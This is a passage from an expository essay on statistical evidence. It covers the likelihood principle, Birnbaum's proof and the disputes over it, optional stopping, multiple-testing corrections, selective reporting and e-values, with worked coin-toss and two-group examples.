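Lew and Greenland leave other tests out of the evidence about v3, but their P-values still depend on results that nobody observed. A more radical view leaves those results out too and relies on likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data. Suppose two experiments test the same hypotheses, and the first experiment's result is, say, four times as probable as the second's whichever hypothesis is true. According to the likelihood principle, the two results provide the same evidence about those hypotheses.

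If the coin lands heads with probability h, each sequence of 12 tosses with 9 heads and 3 tails has probability h⁹(1 − h)³. There are 220 such sequences under the plan to toss 12 times, but only 55 under the plan to stop at the third tail. The likelihood under the first plan is therefore four times the likelihood under the second, whatever h is.

| Probability of heads | Likelihood, 12 tosses planned | Likelihood, stop at third tail | Compared with a fair coin, either plan |
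|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.142 | 0.035 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.258 | 0.065 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 1.6 |

The last column is the same for both plans, so on this view the evidence is the same, even though only one P-value is below 0.05. The principle also supports the experimenter in Pratt's voltmeter story, because a limit that no reading reached does not change the probability of the readings.

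Bayesians follow the principle almost automatically. They multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to 1, which cancels the 220 under one plan and the 55 under the other. If the coin was initially equally likely to be fair or to land heads 75 per cent of the time, the probability that it is fair falls from 0.5 to 0.17 under either plan.

An absurd hypothesis can have the highest possible likelihood. If a hidden mechanism forced the coin to produce exactly the observed sequence, the data had a probability of 1, compared with 1/4,096 for a fair coin. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) denies that the principle commits anyone to such a hypothesis. The principle is a criterion for when two results are the same evidence, and it does not imply that the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is true. A Bayesian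 can add that there are 4,096 possible mechanisms, one for each sequence. If all of them have the same prior probability, the observed tosses have a probability of 1/4,096 given that one of the mechanisms was at work, the same as for a fair coin.

### Birnbaum's argument

Frequentists could dismiss the likelihood principle as something only Bayesians need. In 1962, however, the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that it follows from two principles that many frequentists already accept:

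- Conditionality: if an irrelevant coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the result is the same evidence as if the researcher had run that experiment without the toss. Cox's two instruments are the standard example.
- Sufficiency: if two results of one experiment differ only in a way that carries no information about the hypotheses, they are the same evidence. The order of heads and tails in 12 planned tosses is a difference of this kind.

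Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, discuss a pair of experiments like the two tossing plans. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, Birnbaum's argument runs as follows:

1. Imagine a combined experiment in which a second, fair coin chooses between the two plans.
2. By conditionality, 9 heads and 3 tails after the second coin has chosen the 12-toss plan are the same evidence as if 12 tosses had been the plan all along.
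3. The same is true of the plan to stop at the third tail.
4. Within the combined experiment, 9 heads and 3 tails are four times as probable under the 12-toss plan, whatever the bias of the coin. If someone knows that one of these two results occurred, there is an 80 per cent chance that it came from the 12-toss plan, and finding out which plan it was teaches them nothing about the bias. By sufficiency, the two results are the same evidence.
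5. It follows that 9 heads and 3 tails are the same evidence under either plan, without any second coin.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. It creates a problem for anyone who uses P-values as evidence. A statistician who follows conditionality reports a P-value of 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan, and so treats the two results in step 4 differently. Averaging over the second coin gives both results a P-value of 0.053, which satisfies step 4 but violates steps 2 and 3.

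### Disputes about the proof

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the argument changes the meaning of its terms halfway through. She argues that the two results in step 4 are equivalent only for a statistician who averages over both plans, which conditionality forbids. For the argument to work, the average, 0.053, would have to equal both 0.073 and 0.033. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle.

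Defenders of the proof answer that Mayo has changed one of the principles, but they disagree about which. Peña and Berger think she changed sufficiency, by applying it to the output of a statistical method while applying conditionality to the conclusion a person finally draws. If both principles apply to the final conclusion, someone who reports 0.073 in one case and 0.033 in the other has violated sufficiency. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), who is not the Dawid who wrote about the Higgs boson, thinks she changed conditionality. In *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, and takes her critics' disagreement as a sign that the question is still open.

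Peña and Berger are right about the logic, but Mayo's frequentist, who in effect refuses to apply sufficiency across the two branches of a combined experiment, is also consistent. Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, notes that the statistician John Kalbfleisch proposed a similar restriction in 1975. The dispute is then about whether frequentists ever accepted sufficiency in the form Birnbaum used.

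In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Evans (2013) instead argues that the proof is missing a premise. His analogy is that Ann and Bob may have taken a course from the same professor, and Bob and Carla from another, while Ann and Carla have had no professor in common. Similarly, Evans says, someone can accept each application of conditionality and sufficiency without accepting that two results linked only by a chain of them are the same evidence. Peña and Berger reply that the analogy fails, because if one result is the same evidence as a second, and the second is the same evidence as a third, the first must be the same evidence as the third.

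This reply is convincing if conditionality is an equality. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem for experiments with finitely many results and hypotheses, and checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. In their version, conditionality covers any irrelevant feature of an experiment, not just a coin toss that selects it. Any method that treats this conditionality as an equality must obey the likelihood principle, even without sufficiency. They leave open whether it should be an equality. Some statisticians think conditioning improves the evidence rather than preserving it. If they are right, steps 2 and 3 work in only one direction and the argument fails.

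An example from Evans shows why a frequentist might prefer that reading. An experiment compares two hypotheses, and the observed result is twice as probable under the first. The experiment has two irrelevant features, and the statistician could condition on either. Conditional on one feature, the usual estimate picks the correct hypothesis half the time if the first is true and three quarters of the time if the second is true. Conditional on the other, these rates are one third and five sixths. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so the evidence is the same under the likelihood principle, but not for someone who counts error rates as part of the evidence. Peña and Berger agree that this is a problem for frequentists, who have no general rule for choosing between such features. They add that Birnbaum's proof needs only the weaker kind of conditionality, which applies when a coin toss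 decides which experiment to run.

Gandenberger's *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* replaces sufficiency with the premise that a result of a one-stage experiment is the same evidence as the matching result of a two-stage experiment with the same probabilities. To defend conditionality, Gandenberger imagines two colleagues who measure identical samples with equally precise thermometers and get the same reading. One always uses the same thermometer, while the other won theirs in a coin toss and would otherwise have used a worse one. If the toss counted, the reading could be significant for the first colleague and not for the second. But if the first colleague had won their thermometer in a bet ten years ago, they would have to count the bet too.

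### Birnbaum's change of mind

Birnbaum soon gave up the likelihood principle. According to Mayo, by 1968 he found it plausible only for comparing two hypotheses chosen in advance, where strong evidence for the wrong one is provably rare. In 1970 he wrote to *Nature* to correct an article that had credited him as a supporter. In the letter, reprinted in *Blogging Birnbaum* (2012), he wrote that he had rejected the likelihood concept, and that many regard its failure to limit "seriously misleading interpretations of data" as decisive against it. He preferred what he called the confidence concept, which requires that a measure of evidence rarely give strong support to a false hypothesis and much more often give it to a true one. He later blamed "the monster of the likelihood axiom" on his own formulation of conditionality as an equality.

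None of this makes the proof invalid, and Gandenberger points out that Birnbaum kept refining it while favouring frequentist methods. Anyone who dislikes its conclusion can still reject one of its premises.

Gandenberger suggests that frequentists can also respond by accepting that two results provide the same evidence, but still using a method that treats them differently because they value its long-run record. Neyman and Pearson can respond this way, but Lew, who uses P-values to measure evidence, cannot. Bjørnstad likewise says that the likelihood principle does not concern the evaluation of methods, and that evaluating them remains important. Mayo objects that evidence cannot be separated from the evaluation of methods, because for her the strength of the evidence depends on how well the method could have exposed a mistake.

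### Stopping when the data look good

The strongest reason to side with Mayo is the case of a researcher who stops collecting data only when the result is significant. In Mayo's example, two researchers test whether an average is zero. One plans to take 169 measurements. The other keeps measuring until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at the 169th measurement. If their data are identical, the P-value is 0.05 for the first researcher, but the second was certain to get such a result eventually, even if the true average was zero.

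The two datasets are equivalent under the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes Cox's opinion that the example is enough to refute the principle. Berger and Wolpert instead blame the P-value, because researchers who use it and ignore the stopping rule can guarantee significance.

A calculation partly supports their side. Measured in standard deviations of a single measurement, the observed average is 0.15. A true average of exactly 0.15 makes the data 6.8 times as probable as zero does, but nobody would have picked 0.15 before seeing them. A true average of 0.5 makes the data over 4,000 times less probable than zero does. Suppose a Bayesian gives zero a prior probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest over a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. After these 169 measurements, the probability of zero rises to 0.66. If the researcher had first reached 1.96 standard errors after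 10,000 measurements, it would be 0.94, so data that take that long to reach significance are evidence for the null hypothesis.

But this defence depends on giving special weight to an average of zero. A Bayesian who at first considers every possible average equally plausible will be 97.5 per cent sure, when the researcher stops, that the true average is on the same side of zero as the observed one. The researcher can bring about this conclusion at will, so Birnbaum's worry about misleading interpretations applies to some Bayesians too.

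Gandenberger also assumes that the choice of experiment carries no information about the hypotheses. If a researcher decided to wait for three tails because earlier tosses had shown that tails were rare, the plan would itself be evidence about the coin.

### Other tests as evidence

Under the likelihood principle, B can take A's test into account, because A's result is also an observation. Whether that result matters for v3 depends on how B thinks v2 and v3 are related.

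Suppose that each test has a false positive rate of 0.05 and detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, and that the two tests' errors are independent. B initially gives the null hypothesis for v3 a probability of 0.5. After a positive test, this falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or 0.059.

Now suppose B is certain that the two null hypotheses are either both true or both false, as they might be if v2 and v3 measured the same thing. If A's test is negative, the probability that the null hypothesis for v3 is true becomes (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.23. If A's test is positive, it becomes 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.8²), or 0.004. The table also includes two weaker links between the hypotheses.

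| B's belief about the two null hypotheses | B's test positive, A's result unknown | A's test negative | A's test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true or both false | 0.059 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 80 per cent likely to be both true or both false | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.019 |
| Independent | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

In this model, unlike with a Bonferroni correction, another test can strengthen B's finding, weaken it or leave it unchanged, and nobody has to decide which tests belong to the same family. A researcher studying a drug's effect in 40-year-olds should consider the results for 41-year-olds, but not an unrelated study of earthquakes.

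Who ran the tests also makes no difference. A lone researcher with B's prior beliefs and both results would reach the same probabilities as B. If B learns that A ran a test but not what the result was, the probability stays at 0.059, which is consistent with Effingham and Price's view of other studies.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful when A and B share a sample. If A's test is positive for a relationship known to be impossible, B should suspect that the sample is unusual and trust its own result less. A's result would then matter to B even though their hypotheses are unrelated.

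### Acting on several results

Even if A's result should not change what B believes about v3, it might change what B should do. Suppose each group must decide whether to pay for a follow-up study. The values of the two decisions are separable if their total value is the sum of their individual values, so that the outcome for v2 never changes how worthwhile a follow-up of v3 is.

A theorem shows that if values are separable, someone who wants the best possible worst case can always achieve it without letting other tests affect the decision about v3. If the hypotheses are also independent, the same is true for someone who wants the highest expected value. Adjusting for the other tests is therefore a mistake when only one rule is best.

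The theorem does not prove that researchers should never adjust. Values are not separable for a laboratory that can afford only one follow-up, because it must compare v2 with v3, or when one false claim would discredit an entire paper. Ten independent findings, each with a 0.059 probability that the null hypothesis is true, have only a 0.55 chance of all being real. A group that would lose its reputation over one mistake could sensibly demand more evidence for each finding. This would resemble controlling the familywise error rate, but the group would be doing it because of the harm to its reputation, not because the evidence for any particular finding was weaker.

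A failure of separability also does not justify the usual corrections unless someone shows that they reflect how bad each error would be. Bonferroni treats every false positive as equally bad and ignores the size of an effect, but missing a treatment for a common fatal disease is much worse than missing one for a mild rash.

### Reports that leave results out

The likelihood principle assumes that the reader has all the data. If researchers choose which results to report, the reader's only data are the report itself, and the probability of that report depends on how the researchers chose the results.

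Suppose a team runs five independent studies of one claim, each with a false positive rate of 0.05 and power of 0.8. The last column shows the probability of the reader's information if the effect is real, divided by its probability if there is no effect.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the effect is real | Probability if there is no effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team ran a single study, and it was positive | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
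| The team ran five studies, and exactly one was positive | 0.0064 | 0.204 | 0.03 |
| The team ran five studies and shows one positive result, as it would whenever it had any | 0.9997 | 0.226 | 4.4 |

A reader who mistakes the selected result for the team's only study will think the evidence is almost four times as strong as it is. The full set of results would be strong evidence against the claim. Selection therefore matters even to someone who ignores unobserved results when the data are complete.

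Selective publication can be less harmful when the results concern different claims. Suppose B tests 20 unrelated variables and publishes every positive result but no others. A positive result for v3 is then published with probability 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.05 if it is not, so the ratio is still 16. This agrees with Rubin's comparison to athletes' drug tests. But researchers who test one claim in several ways and report only the one that worked are more like the team with five studies.

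To calculate the probability of a report, the reader must know what the researchers would have reported if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken raised the same difficulty about P-values. A Bayesian can ignore the plan to stop at the third tail, because the report includes all 12 tosses, but cannot ignore a plan to hide failed studies.

### Priors that shrink as hypotheses are added

In some Bayesian methods, the test family still matters because it affects the prior. So-called objective Bayesians choose priors by a general rule rather than from anyone's beliefs. One such rule assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that every null hypothesis under study is true. If the hypotheses are independent and have the same prior probability, that probability must then rise with the number of hypotheses.

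| Hypotheses under study | Prior probability of each null hypothesis | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Under this rule, B could find v3 convincing if it studied nothing else, but doubtful if it also studied 19 other variables. This brings back the original paradox, because it is hard to see why thinking of another, unrelated hypothesis should make anyone less confident about v3.

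A defender can answer that a long list is often a sign of ignorance. Geneticists who scan 20,000 genes usually do so because they have no particular reason to suspect any of them, so a low prior probability of an effect is reasonable for each gene. But it should be just as low for a group that picks one of those genes at random and tests only that one. The prior should depend on what people know about the gene, and the length of the list matters only as a clue to how much they know.

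Priors chosen by rule can also depend on the stopping rule. Peña and Berger note that reference priors, a common type, violate the likelihood principle. For the 12 tosses, a standard rule of this type gives an average estimate for the probability of heads of 0.73 if the plan was to toss 12 times and 0.76 if it was to stop at the third tail. A strict follower of the principle would reject even this small difference.

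Even groups that follow the principle strictly can disagree if they start with different beliefs. If B gives the null hypothesis for v3 a prior probability of 0.5 and a more sceptical group gives it 0.9, the same positive test lowers that probability to 0.059 for B and 0.36 for the sceptical group.

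## E-values, a measure of evidence that also limits errors

E-values are an attempt to measure evidence and limit errors with the same number, as Birnbaum wanted. The name dates from about 2019, although the mathematics is much older.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that a researcher calculates from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value (its average over repetitions of the study) is at most 1, so a large e-value counts against the null hypothesis. In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) explain this as a bet. A ticket costs 1 dollar and pays an amount that depends on the data. If the null hypothesis is true, such tickets make no profit on average, so a ticket that pays 20 dollars is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis.

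The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under some alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher bets that a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the researcher's money by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each tail by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1. After 9 heads and 3 tails, 1 dollar has become 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or 4.8 dollars, whether the plan was to toss 12 times or to stop at the third tail.

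### Why large e-values are rare under the null hypothesis

If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha. This follows from Markov's inequality in two lines:

1. Results with an e-value of 1/alpha or more contribute at least (1/alpha) × (their total probability) to the expected value, and the other results cannot contribute less than zero.
2. The expected value is at most 1, so the total probability of those results is at most alpha.

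At an alpha of 0.05, the threshold is 1/0.05, or 20. The coin's e-value of 4.8 is far below that, even though the P-value was 0.033 under the plan to stop at the third tail.

The bound also holds for researchers who look at the data after every toss. Suppose they stop as soon as their money reaches 20 dollars, or after n tosses if it never does. If the coin is fair, each toss is a fair bet whatever came before, so no stopping rule can raise the average final amount above 1 dollar. By the two lines above, they finish with 20 dollars or more at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is also at most 5 per cent. This result is Ville's inequality. A running e-value that remains valid under any stopping rule is called an e-process.

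Mayo's researcher stops after 169 measurements with a P-value of 0.05. For the same data, the e-value is only 0.52 if the bet is spread over possible averages in a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An e-value below 1 means the bet has lost money. The researcher could keep measuring in the hope of reaching an e-value of 20, but if the true average is zero, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 5 per cent.

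In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) imagine a data scientist who gets a P-value of 0.04 from 10,000 planned observations, then admits that he would have stopped halfway if the results had been lopsided enough. He would have to recalculate the P-value, but an e-process would still be valid.

Some e-values are valid only for a complete batch of data. Grünwald and colleagues give the example of a test that compares two proportions. Researchers can add another batch after completing one, but they generally cannot stop partway through a batch and use the e-value at that point.

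### Choosing alpha after seeing the result

Researchers who use e-values can also choose alpha after seeing the data. To state the guarantee, suppose a false positive at level alpha carries a penalty of 1/alpha, so the penalty at 0.01 is five times the penalty at 0.05. If researchers fix alpha in advance, the average penalty is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. With e-values, this holds even if they choose alpha afterwards, because they can reject at alpha only if the e-value is at least 1/alpha. The penalty therefore never exceeds the e-value, which averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

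P-values have no such guarantee. Many papers mark each result with the strictest of the levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that it meets. If the null hypothesis is true, this practice has an average penalty of 20 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.009 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2.7.

An e-value of 25 therefore justifies rejection at the 0.04 level even if nobody chose that level beforehand, whereas a P-value of 0.04 justifies rejection at the 0.05 level only if the researcher had already chosen it. Fisher could report the 25 as a measure of evidence, and Neyman could use it to make a decision with a known limit on errors. Like a P-value, an e-value does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

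### Fresh data and shared data

Suppose A tests whether v1 is related to v2 and gets an e-value of 18, just short of the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at 0.05. B finds this promising, recruits new people, tests the same relation and gets an e-value of 3. The groups may multiply the two e-values to get 54, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis.

The groups may multiply their e-values whatever B's reason for continuing. If the null hypothesis is true, B's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever A found, so B's study cannot raise the expected value of the product above that of A's e-value alone. If B had decided not to run a study, A's e-value would have stayed the same. Nobody needs to know whether B would also have continued after an e-value of 12. B can use A's data to choose its sample size and the alternative it bets on, as long as it makes both choices before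 seeing its own data.

Fisher's method of multiplying P-values does not allow this freedom. Suppose A claims an effect if its P-value is at most 0.05, and otherwise B collects new data and the groups test the combined P-value at 0.05. If there is no effect, they make a false claim 7.6 per cent of the time. If B collects new data only when A's P-value is below 0.2, the rate is 6.2 per cent. To correct for the excess over 5 per cent, a reader would have to know which rule B followed.

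Selective reporting also invalidates e-values, as Ramdas and Wang warn. If B runs five new studies and multiplies A's e-value by only the largest of the five new e-values, the product is no longer an e-value.

Now suppose that A and B use the same data, as in the original example, and get e-values of 40 for v2 and 4 for v3. They can average the e-values, because the average of two quantities with expected values of at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1, even when the two are dependent. The average is 22, so the groups can reject the joint null hypothesis at 0.05 and claim that v1 is related to at least one of the two variables.

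The product, 160, is valid only if the groups know that the two e-values are independent. In the extreme case, both groups hold the same ticket, which pays 20 dollars with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The product is then 400 with probability 0.05, so its expected value is 20 instead of 1. If v2 and v3 are closely related, A and B hold nearly the same ticket. Ramdas and Wang prove that no rule that treats all the e-values alike and works under any dependence can give a result that is both above 1 and larger than the average.

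### The number of hypotheses still counts

The average of 22 does not by itself show which variable v1 is related to. If the groups want to make a claim about the variable with the larger e-value, a Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of at least 2/0.05, or 40, which A's e-value just meets.

Ramdas and Wang describe a less strict procedure. For two tests, it rejects a null hypothesis if both its own e-value and the average of the two e-values are at least 20. A false positive requires the average to reach 20 if both null hypotheses are true, or the true one's e-value to reach 20 if only one is. Either way, the probability of a false positive is at most 0.05. The table shows the verdict on v2 for three possible e-values, with B's e-value for v3 fixed at 4.

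| A's e-value for v2 | A's test alone | Both tests, Bonferroni | Both tests, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Significant | Significant | Significant (average 22) |
| 37 | Significant | Not significant | Significant (average 20.5) |
| 25 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant (average 14.5) |

With an e-value of 25, A has a finding if its test is the only one in its family, but not if the family also includes B's test. E-values remove the dependence on the stopping rule and on B's reason for collecting more data, but the groups still have to decide which hypotheses belong in the same family.

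Grosso and colleagues draw the same distinction for particle searches. An e-process removes the "look-elsewhen" effect of checking the data repeatedly, but not the look-elsewhere effect of searching many masses. The largest e-value over all masses is not an e-value, but a weighted average is if the physicists choose the weights before seeing the data.

The two camps in the Higgs dispute could therefore have expressed their disagreement as a choice of weights. Suppose the e-value is 1,000 in one energy bin and close to zero in the others. With equal weights on 80 bins, the average is about 12.5, too low to reject the null hypothesis at 0.05. With equal weights on the theoreticians' 26 bins, it is about 38, which is high enough. Grosso and colleagues see the need to choose weights as an advantage, because physicists have to state what they count as "elsewhere" before they search.

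### The cost in power

The threshold of 1/alpha has to work for any e-value, so it is often stricter than a single planned test requires. Grünwald and colleagues consider measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, and test the null hypothesis that the true average is zero. The usual two-sided test at 0.05 rejects this if the observed average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With an e-value designed for the sample size, the observed average must be about 2.72 standard errors away, which corresponds to a P-value of 0.0066. If the usual test has 80 per cent power, the e-value test has 53 per cent, and it needs about 60 per cent more data to reach 80 per cent.

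If the tests of v2 and v3 are of this kind, the original P-values of 0.001 and 0.04 correspond to e-values of about 95 and 3.3. The relation with v2 is then significant even in a family of two tests. The lone researcher and the two separate groups would agree about v3, but only because the evidence for that relation is too weak to be significant even when it is tested alone.

A ticket that pays 20 dollars if the P-value is at most 0.05, and nothing otherwise, avoids the loss of power. It is a valid e-value, and it rejects exactly when the ordinary test does. But if it pays nothing, fresh data cannot help B, because e-values are combined by multiplying them and any product that includes a zero is zero.

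Researchers who can stop early may need less data on average. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, each designed to keep both kinds of error to about 5 per cent. The fixed test needs 280 tosses. The sequential test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, and it needs an average of about 139 tosses if the coin is biased and 138 if it is fair, though some runs take longer than 280. The fixed test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair after 154 heads in 280 tosses, although a fair coin is slightly more likely than the biased one to produce that result.

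Grosso and colleagues see little reason for physicists to give up P-values when they analyse a fixed dataset only once, since such an analysis makes no use of the extra guarantees of e-values.

### Disagreement about the bet

To calculate an e-value, researchers have to choose an alternative to bet on, which an ordinary P-value does not require. After 9 heads and 3 tails, a researcher who bet on a 75 per cent chance of heads has an e-value of 4.8, but one who bet on 90 per cent has only 1.6. Two groups with the same tosses can therefore report different amounts of evidence. They have to choose the bias before seeing the results. If they used whichever bias fitted best afterwards, the expected value of the ratio for 12 tosses of a fair coin would be about 5, whereas an e-value's can be at most 1. They can divide their money between several alternatives in advance, but this is difficult in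 searches for unexpected signals, where physicists deliberately leave the alternative open.

Many null hypotheses also cover a range of possibilities, such as every average between −a and a. An e-value must then have an expected value of at most 1 under every possibility in the range. Grünwald and colleagues show how to construct one from any prior on the alternative. The result is usually a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages each side over a prior, but the researcher must use whatever prior on the null hypothesis makes the e-value valid.

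The Bayesian statisticians Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, doubt that this prior is always useful. When they try the method on the range from −a to a, it seems to put all the prior probability at one or both ends, however wide the range is. They also find the betting interpretation vague, though they welcome the freedom to keep collecting data.

Bon and Robert also object that when researchers test repeatedly, only the first e-value is a coherent Bayes factor, and the product of the e-values does not behave as a product of Bayes factors should. Grünwald and colleagues show that this problem need not arise when the null hypothesis specifies a single value. If B uses A's prior, updated with A's data, as its own prior, the product is exactly the Bayes factor for all the data together. If B starts from a different prior, their product of 54 still limits false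 positives, but it is generally not the Bayes factor that either group would calculate from the combined data.
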